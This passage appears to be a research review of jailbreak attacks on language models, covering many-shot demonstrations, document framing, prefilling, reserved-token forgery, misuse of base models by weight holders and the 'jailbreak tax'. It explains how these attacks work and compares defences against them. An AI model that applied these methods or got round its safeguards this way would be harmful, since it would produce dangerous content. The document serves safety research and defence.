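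In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of two safety-trained models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for the same harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 adversarial demonstrations. With one demonstration, the activations lay among those typical of harmful requests. They moved further away with each increase, and at 16 they lay among those typical of harmless requests. Refusal in chat models depends heavily on such internal differences, so the demonstrations may prevent refusal by changing how the model represents the request.

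### What safety training changes

Safety training could protect a model from this attack by making harmful answers less likely at the start, which raises $C$ in the power law, or by making the model adapt less to harmful examples, which lowers $\alpha$. Only lowering $\alpha$ would stop an attacker who can keep adding demonstrations. If $\alpha$ is 0.2 and $K$ is zero, training that increases $C$ by half forces the attacker to use about 7.6 times as many demonstrations, which is a much greater obstacle when inputs are short than when they are long.

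Anil and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning changed the starting point but left the exponent largely unchanged. They then trained models specifically to respond well after up to ten adversarial demonstrations, and got the same result. The earliest version they measured, a tenth of the way through supervised fine-tuning, already followed the same pattern. This suggests that the speed of adaptation comes mostly from pretraining, in which case a base model should adapt about as fast.

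*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* also compares a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, with its instruction-tuned version. The tuned model started with a lower probability of unsafe behaviour, both on harmful requests and on three sets of personality questions, but with enough demonstrations the probability still rose to its limit. A base model starts closer to that limit, so it should need fewer demonstrations to reach it. The experiment covered only one pair of models and did not give the base model a safety prompt.

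Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, showed that training can affect the slope after all. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples. Some were ordinary conversations, and others contained between 8 and 65 adversarial demonstrations followed by a proper refusal or a polite answer. Half of the attacks used the model's real speaker labels in the fake dialogue, and the other half used made-up ones. When the demonstrations showed the assistant insulting the user, the slope went from −0.013 to 0.001, so further examples no longer helped the attacker. On one set of harmful requests, the slope flattened but did not reach zero, and the researchers estimated that about 256 demonstrations would still jailbreak the model.

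They attribute the difference from the earlier result to the made-up labels, because training without the labels did not generalize to new attacks. Their training examples also contained more demonstrations than those of Anil and colleagues, which may have contributed. The training appeared to preserve the model's ability to learn a harmless task from examples, so a model can evidently learn to ignore bad examples without ignoring all examples. But the model learned this through further training, and there is no reason to expect it in a base model.

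### Harmless examples in the mix

The HHH prompt contains only examples of ordinary help. Such examples might reinforce the idea of a decent assistant, or they might teach the model that the assistant does whatever it is asked. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) tested this with demonstrations in which the assistant answered both harmless and harmful requests. Their main comparison used four safety-trained models, 1,404 harmful test requests and up to 128 demonstrations.

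The two kinds of example were not interchangeable. For a fixed total, replacing harmless examples with harmful ones generally increased compliance in three of the models. To isolate the effect of the harmless ones, Dai and Patel held the number of harmful examples fixed and fitted

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log(N_h + 1) + \beta_2 \log(N_b + 1),$$

where $p$ is the probability of complying with the test request, $N_h$ is the number of harmful examples and $N_b$ is the number of harmless ones. A negative $\beta_2$ means that harmless examples protect the model. The last column of the table converts $\beta_2$ into the effect of 32 harmless examples.

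| Model | Compliance with no examples | $\beta_2$ | Change in the odds of compliance from 32 harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 22.4% | −0.201 | Down by about 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 33.8% | −0.178 | Down by about 46% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct | 15.7% | −0.012 | No significant effect |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10.3% | +0.032 | Up by about 12% |

With 16 harmful examples and 48 harmless ones, Llama complied 10.5 percentage points less often than with no examples. The harmless conversations apparently made Llama more likely to act as a careful assistant, although most of them had nothing to do with safety.

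gpt-oss barely moved. Its compliance stayed low whatever the mix, and the order of the examples changed it by only one or two points. Dai and Patel suspect that OpenAI had trained it to resist many-shot attacks. The resistance is specific to this kind of attack, since rewriting requests as stories usually worked on gpt-oss.

The effect of harmless examples also depended on the stage of training. An earlier version of the OLMo model, which had gone through only supervised fine-tuning, complied more with harmful requests when the context included more harmless examples ($\beta_2 = +0.092$). Thirty-two harmless examples raised the odds of compliance by about 38%. The effect disappeared after *direct preference optimization*, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate preference model.

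Dai and Patel left base models for future work. If a base model resembles OLMo after supervised fine-tuning, a prompt containing only helpful answers could make harmful compliance slightly more likely, but if it resembles Llama, the same prompt would make harmful compliance less likely. Either effect would be modest, which is compatible with the red-team experiment in which fourteen sample conversations did no better than one. A test on base models would need a different measure, because Dai and Patel counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as compliance.

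Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, tested the inference account itself on seven models that handle both images and text, all of them safety-trained. Their formula is the one in the worked example, written in log-odds. Each harmful demonstration adds evidence $\alpha_i$, each safe one subtracts $\beta_j$, and an extra term removes the evidence that similar harmful demonstrations share:

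$$L = \log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} + \sum_i \alpha_i - \sum_j \beta_j - \sum_{i<j}\gamma_{ij}$$

The probability of the harmful source is $1/(1+e^{-L})$. The table shows results for text attacks on two of the models.

| Demonstrations | Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5% | 10.8% |
| 4 harmful | 43.5% | 29.2% |
| 8 harmful | 53.1% | 35.7% |
| 12 harmful | 61.7% | 46.9% |
| 2 harmful and 6 safe | 25.8% | 12.2% |
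| 4 harmful and 4 safe | 38.5% | 28.6% |

Six safe demonstrations nearly cancelled two harmful ones. An equal mix left both models far more harmful than with no demonstrations, as the worked example would suggest. Variety also helped the attacker. Eight harmful demonstrations succeeded 26.2% of the time on GPT-5.4 when they came from a single category of harm, and 41.9% when they came from eight categories. Anil and colleagues had similarly found that examples from the discrimination category alone did not make Claude 2.0 answer deceptive requests. Examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception itself, so an attacker doesn't need an example of the harm they are after.

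These results support the general idea more than the exact formula, because many theories would predict that more harmful examples, or a larger share of them, produce more harm. Qwen3-VL-8B's activations under different contexts fitted two clusters better than one, three or four, which is more specific evidence. But this result comes from one model and doesn't show that the clusters correspond to a careful and a compliant assistant.

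### Later examples count for more

The simplest form of the inference account wrongly predicts how the order of examples affects compliance. Dai and Patel gave their models 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in different orders. Putting the harmful ones last instead of first raised compliance by 35 percentage points for Gemma, about 19 for Llama and about 13 for OLMo. Harmful examples in the middle had about as little effect as those at the beginning, so the effect depended on whether any were near the final request.

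Chen and colleagues tested a single refusal at different positions in a context with 32 harmful demonstrations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed 63.5% of the time without the refusal, 58.0% with it at the beginning, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it at the end, after the request. The refusal at the end reduced failures far more than the simple formula predicts, since a factor of 4.75 is negligible against 32 harmful answers.

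This is a problem for the usual way of prompting a base model, because the HHH prompt and URIAL both come at the start of the context and get further from the latest turn as the conversation grows.

Chen and colleagues attribute the strength of the final refusal to the model's earlier training. They argue that processing examples affects the model much like a small amount of fine-tuning on them. Safety training has taught the model to respond to very different harmful requests in nearly the same way, so one clear refusal shifts it strongly in a direction it has already learned, whereas harmful examples shift it in many directions. The argument relies on approximations and is hard to test directly. If it is right, a base model would benefit less from a final refusal, because its tendencies to refuse are weaker and more varied.

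### Defences and who can use them

Every result in the next table comes from a safety-trained model. The percentages are failure rates under attacks with many adversarial demonstrations, except that Zhang and colleagues used eight.

| Defence | Tested by | Failures without it | Failures with it | What the defender must control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals before the attack | Anil and colleagues | 61% | 54% | Beginning of the context |
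| Ten refusals before the attack | Chen and colleagues | 63.5% | 55.0% | Beginning of the context |
| Warnings before and after the attack | Anil and colleagues | 61% | 2% | Beginning and end of the context |
| One refusal after the request | Chen and colleagues | 63.5% | 4.2% | End of the context |
| Safe demonstrations added when a detector is unsure | Zhang and colleagues | 53.1% | 24.4% | End of the context and a separate detector |
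| Training against many-shot attacks | Ackerman and Panickssery | 45% | 2% | The weights |

Refusals at the beginning, where a safety prompt would put them, did little in both tests. The closing refusal remained effective as Chen and colleagues increased the attack to 256 demonstrations, and it barely changed Llama's behavior on ordinary tasks. Llama's refusal rate for harmless requests on XSTest rose from 9.0% to 9.2%, and its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 78.1 to 77.8. The closing refusal also reduced failures on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though those models had failed only about 10% of the time under the many-shot attack.

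The detector in Zhang and colleagues' defence limits the loss of performance on ordinary tasks. Adding safe demonstrations to every request lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's average score on these tasks from 72.1 to 70.3. The detector leaves requests unchanged when they seem harmless and can refuse the worst ones outright. With it, the score was 71.5 and the defence worked better.

A host could try the closing refusal on a prompted base model by inserting a safety demonstration after the user's material each time. Chen and colleagues tested this layout on chat models. The demonstration follows the user's request, so the last exchange before the reply is about something else. The chat models still answered the original question, judging by their scores on ordinary tasks, but a base model continuing a transcript might skip the question and write a new one. Placing the demonstration just before the request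 would avoid this, though none of these studies tested that arrangement on a base model.

A host can also make it harder for a chat user to forge examples. Anil and colleagues point out that their attack ordinarily needs developer access, because chat products don't let users insert replies on the assistant's behalf. A user can still type a fake dialogue into a single message. Special tokens mark the real turns in a chat model's input, and a host can remove these tokens from the user's text, which forces the attacker to use imitation labels. In Ackerman and Panickssery's experiments, that step alone raised the share of appropriate answers on one set of harmful requests from about 55% to 99%, although on the insult test the share reached only 27% or 46%, depending on the judge. On Anil and colleagues' insult test, however, unusual labels seemed to make the attack more effective.

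This protection is weaker for a prompted base model because its labels are usually ordinary words, so a user can type a fake exchange that looks exactly like a real one. The host can filter out its own labels, but the model has never learned to treat only one set of labels as genuine, and it may treat any consistent substitute as part of the transcript.

If a host adds its own refusal or warning at the end of the prompt, that text comes after anything a customer with a developer's access can write, unless the host also allows prefilling. Prefilling lets the customer write the start of the model's reply, which comes after the host's text and directly before what the model writes next.

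Defences that add text to the context don't work against someone who has the model's weights, because they can leave that text out. The effects of training against many-shot attacks remain in the downloaded weights, at least until that person trains them away, but this training turns the base model into a safety-trained one. With a prompted base model, someone who has the weights doesn't need demonstrations to outweigh refusals, and can use them to improve the harmful answers instead.

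## Changing the kind of document the model is asked to continue

Adversarial demonstrations keep the dialogue and add examples of the assistant behaving badly. An attacker can also try to remove the assistant through *document framing*, which means writing the context so that it reads as a manual, a forum thread, a chapter of a novel or some other text instead of a dialogue with a careful assistant. A base model continues such a text the way similar texts usually continue, and many of those contain nobody who would refuse.

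### The assistant as one character among many

The same base model, with the same weights, can continue a question differently depending on the kind of document the question appears in. If a forum thread is titled "How long does a sprained ankle take to heal?", the model will probably continue with replies from strangers, one running again after ten days and another still in pain a year later. Under a textbook heading, the same question leads to a paragraph on the grades of ligament injury and the usual recovery time for each. If a customer types it into a health insurer's support chat, the agent will probably reply that they can't give medical advice but can provide a nurse's number. Declining to answer is an obvious continuation only in the support chat.

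These continuations are invented, but researchers routinely switch formats like this. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* used base models to imitate Reddit users and people talking to a chatbot. The Reddit context contained a thread title, the original post and the replies so far, each under a username. The chatbot context contained turns labelled for a user and an assistant. Neither included an instruction, so the models could rely only on the layout and the earlier messages.

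*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a base model to an author who can write many characters. In a story completed by the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a man gives a former colleague a lukewarm reference because he secretly wants the job himself. The same model can also continue a dialogue with a helpful assistant. In this view, a prompt like Anthropic's HHH prompt brings out the assistant character, and later training refines it.

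Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is. They cite research that found a direction in chat models' activations that is associated with being an assistant. The same direction exists in the corresponding base models, where it seems to represent helpful human characters. A base model therefore already represents traits that an assistant can be built from, but it does not write as an assistant by default.

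*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, and adds that behaviour depends on both the persona and the situation. A doctor who won't diagnose strangers by email may discuss a diagnosis at length in a case report. An attacker can therefore change the model's reply by changing either the apparent speaker or the situation.

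### Three changes and who can make them

| Change | Prompted base model | Safety-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting another setting inside the user's turn | Chat user | Chat user |
| Appearing to end the dialogue and start a new document | Chat user can imitate it, context writer can do it fully | Chat user can imitate it, context writer can do it fully if the host accepts raw text |
| Prefilling the answer | Context writer, if the host allows it | Context writer, if the host allows it |

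A weight holder can make all of these changes to either kind of model.

When a user suggests another setting, for instance by asking for a scene in a novel, the dialogue stays intact, with the safety prompt still in the context and the assistant speaking next. The reply then depends on both the assistant's caution and the conventions of the requested text. The story rewrites that worked on gpt-oss show that such a request can defeat a safety-trained model.

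Stories may work well because less of the assistant persona remains active in them. *Many Are My Names* (2026) examined a chat model with sparse autoencoders, which split activations into more interpretable features. When the model played a character in conversation, many features associated with the assistant remained active. This core of assistant features was absent for characters in stories, although both settings used the same narrative features. The finding concerns internal features rather than refusals, so any link to harmful output is a guess.

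Adding text that appears to end the dialogue is a larger change. Developers often pack several unrelated documents into one training sequence, and a base model can learn from this that the text before a document break is mostly irrelevant to the text after it. An apparent break could therefore weaken a safety prompt without contradicting it.

A chat user can try to change the kind of document a prompted base model continues, but doesn't fully control it. The host's software adds the assistant's label after the user's message, and having to continue from that label pulls the text back towards a dialogue. A context writer can leave out the label, the dialogue and the safety prompt.

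### Reserved tokens

Developers of safety-trained models mark the boundaries of a dialogue with *reserved tokens*, vocabulary entries set aside for this purpose, to make the boundaries harder to fake. Lambert describes the chat template as code that turns a list of messages, each with a role, into a single sequence with these tokens between the messages. The host can filter these tokens out of a user's input, so the user can only imitate the end of a turn with ordinary text.

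Training gives the tokens their meaning. A model that has seen many conversations in this format can learn to treat everything inside the user's markers as the user's words, even when the text looks like a new document. If a host applies the template to every request, customers can't remove the dialogue format, even if they write all the messages.

A base model may have learned nothing about chat tokens. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two language models whose chat tokens started with random values and kept them throughout pretraining. The tokens acquired meaning only in the next stage, when the developers trained the models on conversations. In the larger model, the sudden appearance of these tokens made training unstable. The developers fixed this by starting each token from the average of the ordinary tokens that spell its name and giving the model 100 steps to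 adapt. *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources* (2025) notes that the main open-weight models reserve tokens for future versions, which leaves many of them untrained.

Some base models have learned their chat tokens. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), a study of undertrained tokens, found that models had apparently been trained on some special tokens that should have been absent from their training text. The tokens probably came from code and guides about language models. Newer base models may also have been trained on whole conversations in chat format.

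The host of a base model that hasn't been trained on reserved tokens has to choose between plain labels, which a user can type, and reserved tokens, which the model doesn't understand.

Further training can also change how a model behaves in its chat format. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, trained three small chat models to imitate larger ones on harmless instructions, then tested all three in their usual chat format. For Gemma-2-2B, training with the chat template raised the attack success rate on SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests, from 16% to 51%. The same training without reserved tokens raised it only to 19%. The other two models also lost more safety when trained with the template. Training with the template made the models better at following instructions, which may explain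 part of the difference, though Budathoki and colleagues argue it doesn't explain all of it.

### Text to continue and text to consult

Safety-trained models can also respond differently to the same text depending on how the context presents it. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put eight pieces of reckless advice about finance or extreme sports into the context, either as examples of how an assistant answers or as excerpts from documents to consult. They then asked questions on other subjects to see how often the bad advice would spread into the new answers.

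Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time when the harmful advice was presented as documents. When the advice was presented as an assistant's answers, the rate was 30.0 percentage points higher for finance and 31.6 points higher for sports. The document label made Gemini much safer here, so calling something a document doesn't by itself make a model less safe. But asking Gemini to continue in the style of the documents raised the rate for finance from 0% to 68%. The same request with harmless documents produced no misaligned answers.

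This sensitivity varies between models. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no difference between the two presentations, but Grok 4.1 showed one. When asked to continue the pattern, Grok also often followed bad advice in the assistant's earlier turns but largely ignored the same advice in the output of a software tool. Gemini didn't distinguish between these sources in this way.

Liu and colleagues did not test base models, but there is good reason to expect them to be worse at consulting a passage without also taking on its style, because pretraining trains a model to continue every text it is given. On Gemini, a system message that marked the material as untrusted evidence reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 40–56% to zero, even when the user's message asked the model to continue the pattern. A similar warning could make a base model's replies more careful too, but the warning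 would have no built-in priority over what a user writes later.

### Prefilling a compliant answer

Prefilling adds only a few words and can leave the safety prompt and the dialogue untouched. It works because safety training changes the first few tokens of an answer much more than the rest. Qi and colleagues measured the effect with the harmful answers they had generated for their 330 test requests. They gave the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B the first $k$ tokens of each answer and let the models continue:

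$$\hat y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{\le k}),$$

where $x$ is the request and $y_{\le k}$ is the supplied opening. As $k$ increased, the share of harmful outputs rose quickly from near zero to over 50%. A short opening thus removed much of the difference between these models and their base versions. The weakness persisted in newer models, since Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, found that prefilling was consistently effective against all the major open-weight models they tested.

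In Marks and colleagues' terms, a compliant opening is evidence that the character speaking complies. This explanation applies equally to base models, because it assumes only that the model predicts consistent text. Prefilling removes the refusal opening that a safety prompt largely depends on, but the prompt stays in the context and may still influence the rest of the answer. The size of that influence is unknown, because Qi and colleagues tested base models only with refusal openings.

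Chat users can't prefill an answer, but they can try to make the model write a compliant opening itself. Qi and colleagues point out that attacks using an optimized suffix usually search for a string that makes an affirmative opening more likely. Marks and colleagues doubt that such a string, often gibberish, makes the assistant seem like a more compliant character. They think it exploits a flaw in the model to produce the compliant opening, which then leads the model to keep complying.

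Developers can train a model to stop and refuse after it has begun a harmful answer, but a base model has had no such training. When Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples that began as harmful answers and then turned into refusals, it often became more robust.

### Testing base models with unfinished passages

A base model could refuse every question in a safety test and still continue a harmful passage that someone else had started. Refusal normally involves one speaker asking and another declining, but an unfinished manual has a single writer who is already giving instructions, so "I can't help with that" would be an odd continuation. A safe continuation can instead turn into a warning, stay too vague to use, or change the subject.

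*Safety Pretraining* released jb-completions, a test made by rewriting existing collections of harmful requests as the beginnings of texts for the model to complete. A harmless equivalent would be to replace "How do I bake bread?" with "To bake bread, start by". The researchers made this change because a model fresh from pretraining has not been trained on instructions, so they wanted to measure its tendency to complete unsafe text. An ordinary base model with 1.7 billion parameters had an attack success rate of 44%.

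*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) uses the same collection for base models. In both studies, the researchers switched to ordinary harmful requests after training the models to follow instructions, so a drop in attack success between these stages reflects the change in the test as well as the change in the model.

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) used unfinished passages to generate test data. They needed unsafe answers to test whether their models could recognize them, but most of the public collections they used contained only requests. They rewrote each request as the beginning of a text and had the base model Qwen2-72B continue it. They chose this format to get around the model's safeguards.

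That choice is informative because Qwen base models refuse a fair share of harmful questions. But Li and colleagues used Qwen2-72B to produce test material and didn't measure how often its continuations were unsafe, so there is no rate to compare with its refusal rate. *Safety Pretraining* doesn't compare the two formats on one base model either. The idea that a base model's refusals don't predict safe continuations therefore rests mainly on how base models work, and the size of the gap between the two formats is unknown.

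Scores from unfinished passages can mislead in other ways. Counting refusal phrases does not work, because a safe continuation may contain none. Irrelevant output can also look safe, as it can when the prompt is a question. Li and colleagues tested their own small models against attacks and reported both how often the models failed to refuse and how often the output complied with the request, because the two can differ. Tests of a base model need a similar check, such as asking it to finish harmless passages in the same style.

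This format also covers only some kinds of document. A passage that has already begun to give instructions resembles a prefilled answer without the dialogue. The format doesn't test how a model continues a forum thread where some people object and others help, or a story whose characters have reasons to keep a secret.

### Evidence on framing in base models

No published study seems to have given a prompted base model the same harmful requests framed as a dialogue, a forum thread and an article and compared the results. The closest result on refusals is that Pythia 12B refused far more often when the context began by describing a polite AI assistant. The reverse experiment, in which the description leads away from the assistant, is missing.

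Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, measured the effect of naming a source. They trained one base model in the ordinary way and another with each page's web address placed before its text, dropping the addresses for the last 10% of training. They then sampled 4,096 short texts from each model, using either no prompt or the address of English Wikipedia, and scored them with an automatic toxicity classifier.

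Wikipedia's address lowered average toxicity for both models, and more for the one trained with addresses. So even an ordinary base model writes differently when a few characters suggest a particular source. The experiment included no assistant, safety prompt or harmful requests, so it doesn't show how easily a new framing would override a prompt.

Toxicity is also a poor measure of misuse risk, which matters most here. An encyclopedia is more polite than the average web page and often more informative, including about dangerous subjects. For the model trained with web addresses, adding the address of a trivia site raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, from 54.7% to 60.9%, while adding the address of the message board 4chan lowered it to 53.6%. The ordinary model hardly benefited from addresses chosen to suit each test. Its average over ten tests rose from 55.7%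 to 55.8%. A framing can therefore make text more accurate as well as more polite, at least for a model that has learned what the cue means, and a toxicity score would measure only the change in politeness.

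## What someone holding the weights can obtain

Someone who has downloaded a model can delete its safety prompt and write the whole context, so they don't need an attack that overcomes the prompt. The risk then depends on how useful the model's harmful answers are and how much work it takes to get them. The two main routes are prompting the base version and removing the refusals of the safety-trained version.

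Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested base models in *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning* and concluded that they are capable enough to be worth misusing. Many people had assumed they were not, because base models often repeat a question or drift off topic instead of answering it.

### Harmful demonstrations in a base model

Wang and colleagues collected 240 harmful questions, 30 in each of eight categories: illegal activity, hate speech, malware, fraud, physical harm, pornography, privacy violations and economic harm. They put the questions to five base models, three sizes of Llama-2 and two 7-billion-parameter models from China, Baichuan2 and InternLM. Before each question they placed three demonstrations they had written, each showing a harmful question from a different category with a long, willing answer.

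For comparison, they gave the same models question and answer labels alone, the URIAL prompt, or three plainer demonstrations with answers written by text-davinci-001, an older OpenAI model. They also fine-tuned the chat version of each model on a small set of harmful examples and asked it the questions without demonstrations.

GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities. *Relevance* meant obedience, with 5 for an answer that does what the user wanted and 1 for one that refuses or misses the point. *Clarity* rewarded concise, well-organized answers, *factuality* rewarded accuracy, *depth* rewarded supporting explanation, and *detail* rewarded technical detail. The instructions told GPT-4 not to lower a score because an answer was illegal or unethical. The average of the five is the study's risk score. These are the results for Llama-2-70B:

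| What the model had | Relevance | Clarity | Factuality | Depth | Detail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, labels only | 3.55 | 4.01 | 3.86 | 2.21 | 2.02 | 3.13 |
| Base model, URIAL | 1.22 | 4.99 | 4.99 | 3.77 | 1.49 | 3.29 |
| Base model, plainer demonstrations | 4.72 | 4.30 | 4.47 | 2.50 | 2.55 | 3.71 |
| Base model, researchers' demonstrations | 4.22 | 4.97 | 4.85 | 3.65 | 3.30 | 4.20 |
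| Chat version after harmful fine-tuning | 3.14 | 4.86 | 4.79 | 3.44 | 2.28 | 3.70 |

The model complied with almost none of the requests when prompted with URIAL, but with most of them when prompted with three harmful demonstrations. Wang and colleagues replaced URIAL's examples with the harmful ones, so the experiment shows how the model behaves once the safety prompt is gone, which is the more relevant case for someone who has the weights. It doesn't show whether three harmful demonstrations could outweigh a safety prompt that is still in place.

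The pattern was similar for the other base models:

| Base model | Relevance with URIAL | Relevance with harmful demonstrations | Average risk with harmful demonstrations | Average risk of the fine-tuned chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.52 | 4.44 | 4.30 | 3.93 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.32 | 4.25 | 4.15 | 3.75 |
| Llama-2-70B | 1.22 | 4.22 | 4.20 | 3.70 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 2.57 | 4.41 | 3.80 | 3.54 |
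| InternLM-7B | 3.02 | 4.30 | 3.99 | 2.96 |

Model size made little difference to the risk score within the Llama-2 family. The quality of the demonstrations mattered more. When Llama-2-7B was given terse demonstrations instead of detailed ones, relevance hardly changed (from 4.44 to 4.42), but depth fell from 3.93 to 2.75 and detail from 3.52 to 2.83. Drawing all three demonstrations from one category also lowered depth, to 3.32. Scores levelled off at three demonstrations.

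The demonstrations therefore seem to affect compliance and answer quality separately. Even the plainer ones made the model comply with the request, but the model also imitates their quality in its answer.

### What the risk scores measure

The average is a poor measure of risk because it combines largely unrelated qualities. With URIAL, Llama-2-70B refused nearly everything but scored 3.29, higher than the 3.13 it scored with labels only, because a clear and accurate refusal gets almost full marks for clarity and factuality. That a refusing model can score above 3 also weakens Wang and colleagues' claim that their method works in Chinese, German and French, which they base on average risk scores staying above 3 in those languages.

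Refusals do badly on only two qualities, relevance and detail. On those two alone, Llama-2-70B scores 3.8 with the researchers' demonstrations, 3.6 with the plainer ones, 2.8 with labels only and 1.4 with URIAL. The fine-tuned chat version scores 2.7. The demonstrations still turn a model that refuses into one that mostly obeys, but the researchers' careful writing makes much less difference than the averages suggest.

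In the comparison with fine-tuning, the base models also beat only a rather weak version of malicious fine-tuning, and better versions exist. A chat model that has lost its refusals should score near 5 for relevance, but the fine-tuned Llama-2 models scored 3.92, 3.28 and 3.14, with the largest model lowest, so the fine-tuning had probably left many refusals in place. The fine-tuned models also had no demonstrations showing them how detailed an answer should be.

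The larger problem is that nobody checked whether the answers would help a criminal. Wang and colleagues revised the judge's instructions until people approved 87.5% of GPT-4's explanations for its scores, but a person can approve an explanation without knowing whether the procedure being scored would work. This matters less for hateful posts and fraudulent advertisements, which do their harm as text and whose quality an ordinary reader can judge, than for instructions for malware or for injuring someone, which can look excellent but fail.

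All five models date from 2023. Newer models contain more knowledge, which makes a compliant answer more useful, but some, such as the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, also refuse far more often. Three demonstrations may not be enough to make such a model comply, although many safety-trained models have complied when given a larger number of demonstrations.

### How capable base models are

Base models' willingness to answer would matter less if they were much less able than their chat versions. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared base and chat versions of models with 600 million to 1 trillion parameters on mathematics and on MedCalc, a test of clinical calculations. Each model had 20 attempts at each question, and a question counted as solved if any attempt was right.

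On MedCalc, without worked examples, the base version beat the chat version in six of eight pairs. The base version of Kimi-K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot, solved 76.2% of the questions and its chat version 70.1%. With worked examples, the base version reached 89.4%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base version of Llama-3-70B beat the chat version by 32.7 percentage points without examples, but by only about four points with eight examples. The chat model could evidently solve most of the problems, so part of the gap without examples probably comes from how it formatted its answers.

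These figures favor the base models in one respect. Munjal and colleagues made each base-model attempt begin with a different token, while the chat models answered 20 times without that constraint. Varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one.

Counting the best of 20 attempts also assumes that somebody can recognize the right answer. If a model is right with probability $p$ on each attempt, and attempts are independent, it solves a question with probability

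$$1-(1-p)^{20}.$$

If each of 20 independent attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 77% when $p$ is only 7%. Real questions differ in difficulty and real attempts are not independent, so Kimi-K2's accuracy on a single attempt may have been much higher, but it can't be determined from the score. A low success rate is often enough for an attacker who can easily check the results, for example by running code, but a novice who gets 20 different laboratory procedures has no such check.

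*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), however, tested six pairs of models on their knowledge of real-world statistics and found that the chat version matched or beat its base version overall in every pair, though it lost on some individual tasks. Together, these results suggest that base models have most of the knowledge and problem-solving ability of their chat versions, but that users may need to provide examples, make several attempts and check the output to get usable answers.

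### Quality lost in getting past refusals

A safety-trained model may give worse answers when somebody tricks it into answering. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to measure this without having to judge whether a harmful answer is any good. They taught models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, in mathematics and biology, and then attacked those refusals. The *jailbreak tax* is the share of the original accuracy that the attack destroys:

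$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after the attack}}{\text{accuracy before}}$$

Only questions that the attacked model actually answers count towards the accuracy afterwards, so the tax is separate from the attack's success rate.

Attacks differed widely in how much they reduced the accuracy of the model's answers. Attacks in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request reduced accuracy on mathematics by up to 92%. The model still answered the rewritten question, but its reasoning was often wrong. Fine-tuning the refusals away reduced accuracy very little, as did many-shot attacks. Attacks with similar success rates could reduce accuracy by very different amounts, so a high success rate is weak evidence that the answers are useful.

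The two methods that reduce accuracy only slightly both leave the question's wording unchanged, as do Wang and colleagues' demonstrations. A base model also refuses less often. Demonstrations should therefore have little effect on a base model's accuracy, though Nikolić and colleagues tested only chat models.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured the same loss in Anthropic's models, using 28 attacks and five biology and general science tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model, lost 7.7% when allowed the most time to reason. Nikolić and colleagues had found no such improvement from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to the 405-billion-parameter version.

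The choice of attacks may explain the disagreement. In Zhu and colleagues' set, 19 of the 28 attacks disguised the question with some kind of code, and a model's accuracy closely tracked how well it decoded the question. Strong models can read codes that weak models can't. The other nine attacks only slightly reduced accuracy for models above Haiku 4.5. Someone with the weights can run the model without a filter, so they don't need to disguise the question.

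Attacks meant to overcome refusals can also lower a model's performance. The strongest models lost almost nothing on tests that mostly require remembering facts, but they lost more on tests that require reasoning. In a preliminary experiment on a task with many steps, a subset of the attacks cut the performance of an Opus 4.6 variant without refusals by 40% on average. Since that variant had no refusals to overcome, the loss came from the attack text itself. This is a reason to expect better results from a model that needs no such text, whether a base model or a chat model whose refusals are gone.

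### From a good answer to a successful project

Even a correct answer may not be enough. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, they worked in a laboratory on tasks that together model producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off.

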